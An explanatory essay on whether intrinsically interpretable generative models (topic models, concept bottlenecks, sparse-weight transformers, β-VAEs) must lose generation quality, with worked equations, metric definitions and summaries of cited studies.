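# The trade-off between generation quality and interpretability in generative models built to be interpretable

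## What is an intrinsically interpretable generative model, and what might it lose?

A generative model learns the probability distribution behind a collection of data, such as texts, photographs or recordings, and draws new examples from it. The best-known ones, large language models and image generators, are black boxes because their weights and internal signals are numbers with no evident meaning, even to someone who can inspect them. An intrinsically interpretable generative model has parts that a person can understand, such as topics, named concepts or musical pitches. Its designers build these parts in before training, and the model uses them to produce its output.

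Researchers disagree about whether an intrinsically interpretable model has to produce worse output. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set out to refute the common view that interpretability reduces capability. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in their survey, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. They describe older transparent models as too weak for complex language tasks and newer ones as competitive, but they still list balancing readability and expressive power as an open problem.

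### How a black box produces a sentence or an image

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers, which mix them together. The result is a single vector $h$, the hidden state, used to predict the next token. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary also has a vector $W_y$, and the product $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$ is that token's score, or logit. The program converts the logits into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Training rewards only good probabilities, so no single number in $h$ needs to represent anything a person would recognise.

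Most high-quality image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests one that takes 50 steps and runs its network up to 200 times per image, though newer generators need only one run. Some language models similarly start with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill in several at a time.

### Explaining a model afterwards, or building the explanation in

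Post-hoc interpretation explains a model that has already been trained without regard to readability. Some methods perturb the input and record how the output changes. Others examine the model's internal states. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as the tense of a sentence, from the hidden state $h$. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in $h$, but the model may not use it, as Madsen and colleagues stress. The survey criticizes post-hoc methods in general on similar grounds, because most of them approximate the model's computation from outside.

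Gao and colleagues use a test of causal necessity to separate intrinsic designs from post-hoc ones. The interpretable components must lie on the "critical computation path", so that a change to them directly changes the output. Most neurons in any black box would pass this test, so the components must also mean something to a person, which is the harder requirement. Some borderline designs keep a residual channel, an unlabelled path that carries whatever the interpretable components fail to represent. The survey classes these as intrinsic designs that give up some transparency for capability.

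The survey sorts language models under five design principles and identifies a likely drawback of each. Computations with a clear mathematical meaning may be less expressive and slower to train. Variables aligned with human concepts may limit capacity or require labelled data. A model that keeps different factors in separate subspaces is hard to train without heavy supervision or a loss of flexibility. Separate modules need a routing mechanism, which complicates training. Strong sparsity can make a model both harder to optimise and less expressive. These drawbacks are reasons to expect a trade-off, but they don't show how large it is.

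### Four designs

*Latent topics.* A latent topic is a hidden variable that makes a group of related words more likely to appear. The classic model is that of Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. To generate a document, it draws a length and then a mixture of topics, perhaps 70% finance and 30% sport. For each word it draws one topic from the mixture and one word from that topic's list of word probabilities. A document $\mathbf{w}$ of $N$ words then has the probability

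$$p(\mathbf{w}) = \int p(\theta \mid \alpha) \prod_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{z_n} p(z_n \mid \theta)\, p(w_n \mid z_n, \beta)\, d\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the mixture, $z_n$ the topic behind the word $w_n$, $\beta$ the table of word probabilities, and $\alpha$ a parameter that fixes which mixtures are common. A person can read both the mixture and the word lists. But nothing in the product depends on word order, so "the bank sued the club" and "the club sued the bank" are equally probable. That does little harm in a tool for sorting documents, and it makes the model useless as a writer of sentences. Blei and colleagues were also careful about the name: they made no claim for the topics beyond their usefulness in representing distributions over words.

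*Concept bottlenecks.* Here the information used for the output must pass through a layer of human-named variables. Koh and colleagues introduced the idea for classifiers in 2020. Steerling-8B, the language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues built at the AI company Guide Labs, applies it to text. Between the last layer and the logits sits a module that rewrites $h$ as a sum of three vectors: $\hat{k}$, a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000; $\hat{u}$, a weighted sum for concepts that the model forms in training and that have no labels; and a remainder $\varepsilon$, the residual channel. Because the last step is linear, every logit splits exactly into three parts (the dot stands for the same product of two vectors as before):

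$$\ell_y = \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{k}}_{\text{known}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \hat{u}}_{\text{unknown}} + \underbrace{W_y \cdot \varepsilon}_{\text{residual}} .$$

Suppose the word "olive" has a logit of 8, with 5 from known concepts, 2.5 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the residual. The 5 is the sum of contributions from individual concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine. Only the known concepts have names, but without the other two parts, the model would have to predict text from those concepts alone, and its predictions would leave out anything not in the concept library.

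Some intrinsically interpretable models have a decoder made of known components. A decoder is the part of a generative model that turns internal variables into output. In *MIDI-DDSP* (2021), a model of musical performance, the network produces settings for a synthesizer rather than a sound wave: the pitch, the loudness, the relative strengths of 60 harmonics, and the strength of a noise signal in 65 frequency bands. It produces 250 sets of settings a second, one for every 64 samples of audio at 16,000 samples per second. The synthesizer then adds up sine waves and filtered noise. *A Review of Differentiable Digital Signal Processing for Music & Speech Synthesis* (2023) explains that vibrating objects tend to produce periodic waves, and that noise can stand in for the rest. In the harmonic version, the frequency of every sine wave is a whole-number multiple of one basic frequency, which suits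 a violin better than a bell.

*Sparse weights.* The last design has no labelled variables. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, a neuron can take part in only a few computations, which the researchers hope a person can follow. To find the circuit behind a task, they looked for the smallest set of components that could still perform it when all the others were frozen at their average values.

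One such task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early layer computes two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single mark. A later layer uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The drawbacks of such models are serious enough that the OpenAI researchers think they are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best models.

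### Measures of quality

Generation quality means how closely the model's output distribution matches real data. For text the standard measure is held-out loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to text it did not see in training:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}) ,$$

where $x^{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. Lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, with base-2 logarithms the bit. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, $e^L$ when $L$ is in nats:

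Suppose a model gives four successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its loss is the mean negative natural log of these probabilities, (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079 + 1.386) / 4 = 1.386 nats, and its perplexity is $e^{1.386}$ = 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens. Small differences in loss matter more than they seem to, because an extra 0.1 nats per token raises perplexity by about 10.5%. Per-token loss and perplexity are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

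For many models with hidden variables nobody can compute the exact loss. Latent Dirichlet allocation is an example, since its formula contains an integral over every possible topic mixture, and *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) uses it to introduce the usual way out, variational inference. One picks a simpler distribution $q(z)$ over the hidden variables $z$ and computes the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

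$$\log p(x) \ \geq\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z)\big] .$$

The right-hand side never exceeds the true log-probability, and the gap grows as $q$ departs from the correct distribution of $z$ given $x$. A model may therefore be better than its ELBO suggests, and a difference between two models' ELBOs may come partly from how tight each bound is. Language models that fill in masks have the same problem. Madsen and colleagues warn that the choice of estimator can change their fitted losses dramatically, so they compare losses computed with the same estimator.

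Likelihood is a poor guide to pictures. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, point to earlier work in which models with high likelihood drew bad images and the reverse. Their own subject, the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network that separates real data from fake, offers no computable likelihood at all. Image researchers mostly report the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They feed real images and a large set of generated ones, typically 50,000, through an image classifier called Inception-v3 and record a vector of internal features for each image. With $\mu_r, \Sigma_r$ as the mean and covariance of the real features and $\mu_g, \Sigma_g$ those of the generated ones,

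$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big) .$$

Lower is better, and zero means that the two means and covariances agree.

The main weakness of FID is that generated images can match real ones in its feature space without looking real. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient Gaussian proxy for a distance between distributions. Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* that a network trained to recognise objects learns to ignore texture and sharpness, which people notice. Yang and colleagues trained a generator to an FID of 0.77 against the training images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. That is better than the 1.68 for real photographs left out of the training set, yet people shown pairs of images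 still preferred the real photographs. That generator had FID in its training objective, but several that did not also score below 1.68. FID can also underrate images, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a study in which it underrated generated faces relative to human viewers. Lucic and colleagues note that a model that stored its training images would get a perfect score. A small gap in FID between a readable model and a black box is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

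Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly, is closer to what users care about but further from the definition of generation quality. A model with lower loss may not have higher benchmark accuracy. Madsen and colleagues cite a study of diffusion language models by von Rütte and colleagues in which the ranking by loss differed from the ranking on downstream tasks.

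### Measures of interpretability

There is no agreed scale for interpretability, according to the survey. Automatic scores are the easiest to obtain. For Steerling-8B, they include the share of each prediction that passes through the concept module instead of the residual. Another language model also rates, from 1 to 5, how well a concept's name matches the words it promotes. For sparse models, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI count the connections in the smallest circuit for each of 20 small coding tasks, and find circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar loss. They call circuit size only a proxy, and spent about a day of a researcher's work on each of three circuits to check that they could understand it. Formal human tests are rarer. In one by Madsen and colleagues, people rated how well various names fitted a concept's characteristic words. They gave the library's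 machine-written labels an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people. This supports the library's labels but does not test whether they help anyone understand a given output, and similar doubts apply to most interpretability scores.

The word "fidelity" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. Jia and colleagues use it for the match between generated and real images, while the survey uses "fidelity gap" for the difference between an explanation and the model's true computation. Fidelity is a fair name for the first, which is generation quality, but how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output is better called faithfulness. A model can have either without the other. A black box may write excellent prose while a post-hoc method explains its computation incorrectly, and a topic model gives an exact account of its computation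 but generates unreadable text.

### Why the baseline matters

To measure how much quality a model loses by being interpretable, researchers need a matched baseline, which is a black-box model with the same data, compute and backbone (the main body of the network) but without the interpretable structure. Otherwise, a gap in quality may have some other cause. Lucic and colleagues gave seven kinds of GAN the same architecture and a large tuning budget, and most reached similar FID values, which suggests that many published improvements had come from extra compute and tuning. An interpretable model's quality can likewise depend on how carefully it is tuned.

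Steerling-8B's average benchmark score comes within roughly 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the shortfall is due to the concept module and how much to the lower training compute. To isolate the module's effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models in pairs, with and without the module, on the same data and with the same optimizer. But in the smallest models, with 10 million parameters, the module accounts for about 89% of all parameters, compared with about 4% in Steerling-8B, so those pairs differ in much more than interpretability.

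Many published comparisons lack a matched baseline, probably because training one costs about as much as training the interpretable model, while strong black-box models are free to download. The OpenAI study of sparse weights instead compared circuits in sparse and dense models with equal loss. This measures the gain in readability at fixed quality, but it leaves out the extra size and compute the sparse model needed to reach the same loss.

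## Why would readable structure cost quality at all?

When an interpretable model generates worse output than a matched baseline, its structure may be unable to express the true distribution of the data. It may also have had too few examples to learn from, or training may have failed to find its best parameters. Theorists treat these causes separately because they have different remedies.

### Three parts of the excess loss

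No model can have an expected held-out loss below the entropy of the data, which is the uncertainty that remains when every predicted probability is exactly right. The amount above the entropy is the excess loss. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a predictor into three parts, and the split also works for generative models if we take held-out loss as the error. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a family of models, such as all topic models with 50 topics. Write $f^*$ for the best conceivable model, $f_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the best member of the family, $f_n$ for the member that best fits the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ for the one that training actually produces. Then, on average over training sets,

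$$L(\tilde f_n)-L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(f_{\mathcal{F}})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(f_n)-L(f_{\mathcal{F}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde f_n)-L(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}} .$$

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) analyses neural networks with the same three parts.

Readable structure can never reduce the approximation error. If an interpretable family lies inside a larger one, then

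$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{readable}}} L(f) \ \geq\ \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{large}}} L(f),$$

because the larger family contains every member of the smaller one, including its best. Networks with sparse weights, for example, are a subset of networks with arbitrary weights. The two sides are equal when the constraint is true of the data, meaning that one of the best models in the larger family already satisfies it.

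Nesting also puts an upper limit on the loss in quality. *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap* (2026) deals with constraints on the shape of a prediction, such as a rule that it must rise whenever a certain input rises. It bounds the accuracy lost to such a constraint by the accuracy a model would lose without the constrained inputs. A model that ignores an input cannot break a rule about it, so the constrained family includes every model that ignores that input. A constraint can therefore have little effect on accuracy simply because the model hardly needed the constrained input.

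The smaller family usually has lower estimation error. By a textbook approximation, this error is about $d/2n$ nats per example for a model with $d$ free parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood to $n$ examples. With 10,000 examples, a model with 1,000 parameters loses about 0.05 nats, and a constrained one with 100 parameters loses about 0.005. The constrained model is therefore better if the constraint adds less than 0.045 nats of approximation error. With a million examples, it is better only if the constraint adds less than 0.00045 nats. A slightly false constraint that helps on a small dataset can therefore hurt on a large one. The smaller family's advantage is less certain for neural networks, because *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points to findings that a larger network can reduce both approximation and estimation error.

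Readable structure can also make training harder. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared methods on tabular data and found that one that searches for the best small decision tree took up to 100 times as long as the usual shortcut. Bottou and Bousquet explain that when computing time is the limit, slower training also increases the estimation error, because the program gets through fewer examples.

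A residual channel changes this analysis because it restores whatever the concepts miss, so Steerling-8B's architecture can still produce the same logits as a black box. Any reduction in quality must therefore come mainly from training. Madsen and colleagues add loss terms that reward accurate and well-separated concepts, and in the later stages they drop the residual at random with a probability of 0.3. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports that similar bypasses raise the accuracy of concept-based classifiers, though their effect on interpretability is still unknown. According to the survey, the trade-off is worst for models that learn concepts without labels, because they need heavy penalties to keep the concepts readable and get no extra information from them.

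### A two-word language

A language in which every document is the ordered pair "A B" provides a simple example of approximation error. Its entropy is zero because a model can give this document a probability of 1.

Now take latent Dirichlet allocation, which ignores word order. Let $q$ be the probability that a word is A, given the document's topic mixture $\theta$. It is the same in both positions. The probability of B is at most $1-q$, so

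$$p(\text{A B} \mid \theta) \ \leq\ q(1-q) \ \leq\ \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The probability of the document is an average of such values over all mixtures, each at most 1/4, so it is also at most 1/4. The loss is therefore at least $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits per document, while the true distribution has a loss of 0. The best such model generates "A A", "A B", "B A" and "B B" equally often, so three quarters of the documents it generates do not exist in the language.

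Only one of the two bits is due to word order. If we counted "B A" as correct too, the model would still produce one A and one B at most half the time, which accounts for the other bit. Extra topics do not help, even if A and B each get their own, because every word draws its topic independently and nothing makes the two words use different topics in the right order. More data and longer training do not help either, because the loss is all approximation error.

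Adding a word-order module, which conditions each word on the one before, can remove this loss. The model can learn that documents start with A and that B follows A, which gives the pair a probability of 1 and a loss of 0. But the topic mixture then no longer influences the text, so a person who reads the mixture learns nothing about how the model produced the document.

The topic model would lose no quality in a language where words were related only through a shared subject, because that is the kind of relation a topic represents. Suppose that half of all documents are "A A" and the other half "B B", so the entropy is 1 bit per document. With one topic for each word and mixtures that are almost pure, the topic model comes as close to 1 bit as we like. Real text has both this kind of dependency and the kind that topics can't represent, and experiments with topic-based language models show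 how much each matters.

### The price of a narrow channel

Some models have a flexible form but limit the information that can pass through their hidden variables. The main example is a version of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE has an encoder $e(z \mid x)$, which turns an image $x$ into a distribution over hidden variables $z$, and a decoder $d(x \mid z)$, which turns $z$ back into an image. To generate a new image, the model draws $z$ from a distribution $m(z)$ and decodes it.

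Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, wanted each hidden variable to respond to a single factor in the images, such as the size or position of an object. They maximised the quality of reconstruction subject to a cap on how far the encoder's output could depart from $m(z)$. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the cap with a price, which they called $\beta$. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, describe the result in terms of two quantities:

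$$D = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log d(x \mid z)\big], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e(z \mid x)}{m(z)}\right],$$

where both averages run over real images and their encodings. The distortion $D$ is the loss that remains when the decoder has the encoding. The rate $R$ is an upper limit on the information that $z$ carries about $x$. The ELBO, the lower bound on log-probability from the previous section, equals $-(D+R)$. An ordinary VAE minimises $D + R$, and a β-VAE minimises $D + \beta R$.

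It follows that a $\beta$ above 1 can only lower the rate and raise the distortion. Let $(D_1, R_1)$ be the best result for a price of 1 and $(D_\beta, R_\beta)$ the best for a higher price. Each is at least as good as the other by its own criterion:

$$D_1 + R_1 \leq D_\beta + R_\beta, \qquad D_\beta + \beta R_\beta \leq D_1 + \beta R_1 .$$

If we add the two inequalities and cancel, we get $(\beta - 1) R_\beta \leq (\beta - 1) R_1$, so the rate cannot rise. The first inequality then gives $D_\beta - D_1 \geq R_1 - R_\beta$, so the distortion grows by at least as much as the rate falls. The ELBO therefore gets worse or stays the same.

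The size of the effect depends on the data. For a single number from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, information theory gives the smallest possible mean squared error $\delta$ at a rate of $R$ bits:

$$\delta = \sigma^2 \, 2^{-2R} .$$

Each bit removed multiplies the error by four. If the variance is 1, three bits allow an error of 1/64, two bits 1/16 and one bit 1/4.

We can put $\beta$ into this formula. If the decoder adds normal noise of fixed variance $s^2$, then $D$ is $\delta/2s^2$ plus a constant, while the rate in nats is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\sigma^2/\delta)$. The sum $D + \beta R$ is smallest where its derivative with respect to $\delta$ is zero, which gives $\delta = \beta s^2$. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 4 thus removes one bit and quadruples the squared error. If $\beta s^2$ is greater than $\sigma^2$, the best choice is to send no information at all. The following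 table applies the formula to an image with three independent features and $s^2 = 0.01$:

| Variance of the feature | Bits at β = 1 | Error at β = 1 | Bits at β = 4 | Error at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.01 | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |

A β-VAE completely drops the feature that varies least. In photographs, fine detail varies much less than broad areas of light and dark, so the model loses it first. Higgins and colleagues warned of poorer reconstructions for this reason.

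The gain in interpretability does not follow from the mathematics in the same way. In the β-VAE the components of $m(z)$ are independent, so a high $\beta$ pushes the hidden variables towards independence. Higgins and colleagues hypothesised that independent variables would match real factors, but they also noted that older methods find independent components that usually match nothing a person would name. Image experiments are therefore needed to test whether accepting the extra distortion yields readable factors.

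### Hidden variables that explain nothing

Reconstruction is not the same as generation, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Alemi and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One design had a powerful decoder that draws an image pixel by pixel and takes the earlier pixels into account. They varied $\beta$ and got these results, in nats per image:

| β | Rate | Distortion | Sum | Reconstructions | New images |
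|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | nearly exact | very poor |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | digit and style preserved | degraded |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | digit preserved, style varies | very good |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | unrelated to the original | good |

At $\beta = 1.10$ the rate was almost zero. The model reconstructed a handwritten 8 as a 3 because the decoder did not use $z$, a failure called posterior collapse. The model's new images still looked good, and its ELBO was almost as good as the best in the table, so someone who checked only the samples or the ELBO would not notice that the hidden variables explained nothing about the images.

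Collapse can happen because the ELBO doesn't reward a model for using its hidden variables. A model with unlimited flexibility can move information from the hidden variables to the decoder, so that $R$ falls and $D$ rises by the same amount and their sum stays at the entropy of the data. Alemi and colleagues showed this with artificial data generated from a hidden variable with two values. Each observation carried 0.5 nats of information about that variable. A VAE reproduced the data distribution almost perfectly with a rate of 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a penalty for missing a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reproduced the data just as well, reached a rate of 0.4999 nats, and recovered the two hidden groups in the right proportions. The results were essentially the same for dozens of random starting points.

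So a hidden variable can be informative without reducing quality much. Across the 209 MNIST runs, the best sum of rate and distortion was 80.2 nats per image, from a model that did not use $z$. The model at $\beta = 1$ was 0.1 nats worse, at 80.3, and its hidden variables encoded the digit and its stroke thickness. But those variables had no names, and MNIST is an easy dataset.

Another way to avoid losing quality is to pursue the two goals separately. In *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) first train a VAE for reconstruction alone. They then learn an invertible transformation from its hidden variables $z$ to new variables $z^*$, which have a simple linear relation to known attributes such as the thickness of a digit. Because they can recover $z$ exactly, the reconstructions are as good as before.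 However, this method interprets a model that has already been trained. Adel and colleagues also propose a method that learns the model and the readable variables together, and they accept that it may reconstruct less well.

### The case that no trade-off is necessary

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy, at least on structured data with meaningful features. For example, American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that takes into account more than 130 factors, to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

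A second example concerns failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms that Rudin and colleagues tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance. Interpretable models let the team find and correct faults in the data, which helped far more than changing the algorithm. Rudin also warns that anyone can create an artificial trade-off by removing parts from a complex model until it does worse. A fair test compares the black box with the best interpretable model that someone has seriously tried to build.

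The theoretical argument concerns what statisticians call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains all the models in a family whose loss is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \leq \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} L(g) + \varepsilon \}.$$

If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions that guarantee this. If the set contains a ball of radius $\delta$ in the space of functions, and every function in the family lies within $\delta$ of some simple one, then the simple function nearest the centre of the ball is also inside the ball. Its loss is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the approximation error of the simple family is at most $\varepsilon$ above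 that of the full family. Such a model may still be hard to find.

Large Rashomon sets tend to arise when outcomes are noisy, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample, so complex models do worse on new data than on training data. The analyst responds by choosing a simpler model family, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. The paper's experiments on 19 datasets with decision trees and linear models confirmed this last step.

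Other studies of tabular data mostly find a small loss in performance. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks, in which the best black boxes beat the main transparent model by less than 5% in accuracy on average. But the loss can be concentrated in a small share of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tested readable rules for decisions about donated kidneys. The rules did almost as well as a black box where two interpretable models both certified the decision. Where only one did, the average cost of errors was 20% or 28% higher than with a black box, depending on which model certified it. Those kidneys made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the additional cost.

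### From tables to text and images

Rudin's 2018 paper excludes raw pixels and sound files from the claim that all algorithms perform alike. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes the difference to noise. Whether someone will be arrested is partly random even given everything in the data, while a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. On this account, vision and language are not noisy, and very complex networks dominate in both.

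That reason fits image classification better than generation. Many words could come next in most sentences, and countless different pictures fit the caption "a chair". Generation is therefore full of noise in Rudin's sense, and one might expect the Rashomon argument to apply after all. I do not think it does, at least in its original form.<br>

The noise argument depends on limited data, because noise favours simple models only when there are too few examples to average it out. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens. With that much data, even subtle patterns can be distinguished from noise, and a model that cannot express them generates worse output.

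A generative model also has to match the whole distribution, while a classifier only has to make the right decision. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and a simple model puts it at 0.9. A classifier that predicts the more likely outcome loses no accuracy, because it makes the same decision either way. A generative model with the same error has an excess loss of about 0.15 nats and produces the rarer outcome only a third as often as it should. Small errors also add up over a long output. An excess of 0.01 nats per token is negligible for one prediction, but over 1,000 tokens it comes to 10 nats, which makes a typical real document about 22,000 times less probable under the model than under the true distribution.

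Randomness in the data doesn't make a false structural assumption true either. Suppose the two-word language contains "A B" and "B A" equally often, so that the order is pure chance. The entropy is now 1 bit, but the topic model still gives each document a probability of at most 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits at best. The randomness halves the excess loss to 1 bit but doesn't remove it, because the second word still depends on the first.

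The existence argument doesn't require noise, only many good models and a readable family that can approximate them. Decision trees and short rule lists can't approximate good models of text and images, but neural networks with some readable parts may be able to. Rudin's example is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from the training images, such as the head of a particular sparrow. Its accuracy was close to that of the black box it was built from. Madsen and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Large networks with equal loss can work in very different ways internally, and a fixed concept library restricts training to networks whose outputs divide into the same concepts. Only experiments can show whether that restricted set includes models as good as the best black boxes.

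*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) derives a trade-off between the complexity of the environment, the performance of an AI system, and the complete faithfulness and interpretability of its explanations. Intuitively, a completely faithful explanation must account for everything the model does, so if the model performs well in a complicated world, the explanation has to be complicated too. A good model of English has to represent a vocabulary, a grammar and a great many facts, so it cannot fit on an index card as Rudin's simple models do. Designers of generative models therefore have to choose which parts of the computation to make readable.

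## What do latent topics cost in text generation?

Topic models represent the subject matter of a text in a form people can interpret, but they leave out almost everything else. They cannot write prose on their own, so in the 2010s researchers added topics to neural networks that could. For a few years, adding topics seemed to improve the networks' predictions. Later experiments showed that most of the gain came from extra context, which a network can use without topics.

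### How latent Dirichlet allocation generates a document

Latent Dirichlet allocation draws a topic mixture $\theta$ for each document, then a topic and a word for each position. Blei and colleagues draw the mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to 1. Documents tend to have one or two dominant topics when the distribution's parameter $\alpha$ is small, and even mixtures when it is large.

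In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) trained such a model on New York Times articles. One of its topics gives high probability to "computer", "phone", "site" and "internet", and another to "film", "movie", "star" and "director". A document generated with 60% of the first topic and 40% of the second might begin "internet film phone site movie star computer". A reader can guess that the subject is films on the internet, but the words don't form a statement about it.

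The words are independent only once the mixture is fixed. If the mixture is unknown, the word "film" makes "director" more likely later, because "film" is evidence for the second topic.

Ignoring word order increases the loss far more in real sentences than in the two-word language of the previous section. If a sentence has ten different words and only one sensible order, the model still gives all $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orders the same probability. Even if it predicted perfectly which ten words appear, the excess loss would be $\ln(10!)/10 \approx 1.51$ nats per word, which multiplies perplexity by about 4.5. Many sentences allow a few other orders, which lowers the excess loss slightly.

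Topic models also handle words such as "the" and "of" badly, because these occur with every subject, and practitioners usually delete them before training. Some topic models take the preceding word into account, but according to *TopicRNN* (Dieng, Gao and colleagues, 2016), using more of the preceding words quickly makes the computation intractable.

### Do people understand the topics?

Chang and colleagues designed two tests of whether a topic means anything to a reader, which held-out likelihood does not measure. In one, word intrusion, a person sees six words in random order. Five are a topic's most probable words, and the sixth is an intruder that is improbable in this topic but probable in another. Most people can easily pick out "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow". A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder.

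In topic intrusion, the person reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each shown as eight words. Three are the document's most probable topics, and the fourth is one to which the model gave a low weight. The score compares the weight of this intruder with the weight of the topic that each of $S$ people chose:

$$\text{topic log odds} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log \theta_{\text{intruder}} - \log \theta_{\text{choice of } s}\big).$$

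The best possible score is zero. If the intruder has a weight of 0.01 and everyone picks a topic with a weight of 0.3 instead, the score is −3.4.

Chang and colleagues applied both tests to three models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight online workers did each task. The oldest model, probabilistic latent semantic indexing, fits a separate topic mixture to every training document and has no distribution from which to draw mixtures for new documents. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the shares of different topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model can learn that some topics tend to occur together, as law and politics might.

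The correlated model predicted best overall, ranking the words of unseen documents highest in five of the six comparisons and having the highest likelihood in three. Yet people generally did worst with its topics on both tests. Across the models, higher likelihood tended to go with lower word-intrusion scores. On Wikipedia, for example, the correlated model's log-likelihood rose by 0.146 nats per word when the number of topics increased from 50 to 150, but people found the narrower topics of large models harder to recognise.

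This is evidence of a trade-off among models that are all meant to be readable, but it is modest evidence. With 150 topics on the Times articles, the correlated model's likelihood was only 0.001 nats per word better than that of latent Dirichlet allocation. Its topics may also have faced a harder test, as Chang and colleagues point out, because an intruder could come from a topic closely related to the one shown. And eight raters are too few to detect such differences reliably, according to Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*

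Human tests are slow and expensive, so most researchers replaced them with automatic coherence scores. The most common one is normalised pointwise mutual information, which measures how often two of a topic's top words $a$ and $b$ occur close together in a large collection of text:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)} .$$

Independent words score 0, and words that only occur together score 1. If two words each appear in 1% of short passages and appear together in 0.5%, they score 0.74. A topic's coherence is the average score over all pairs of its top words.

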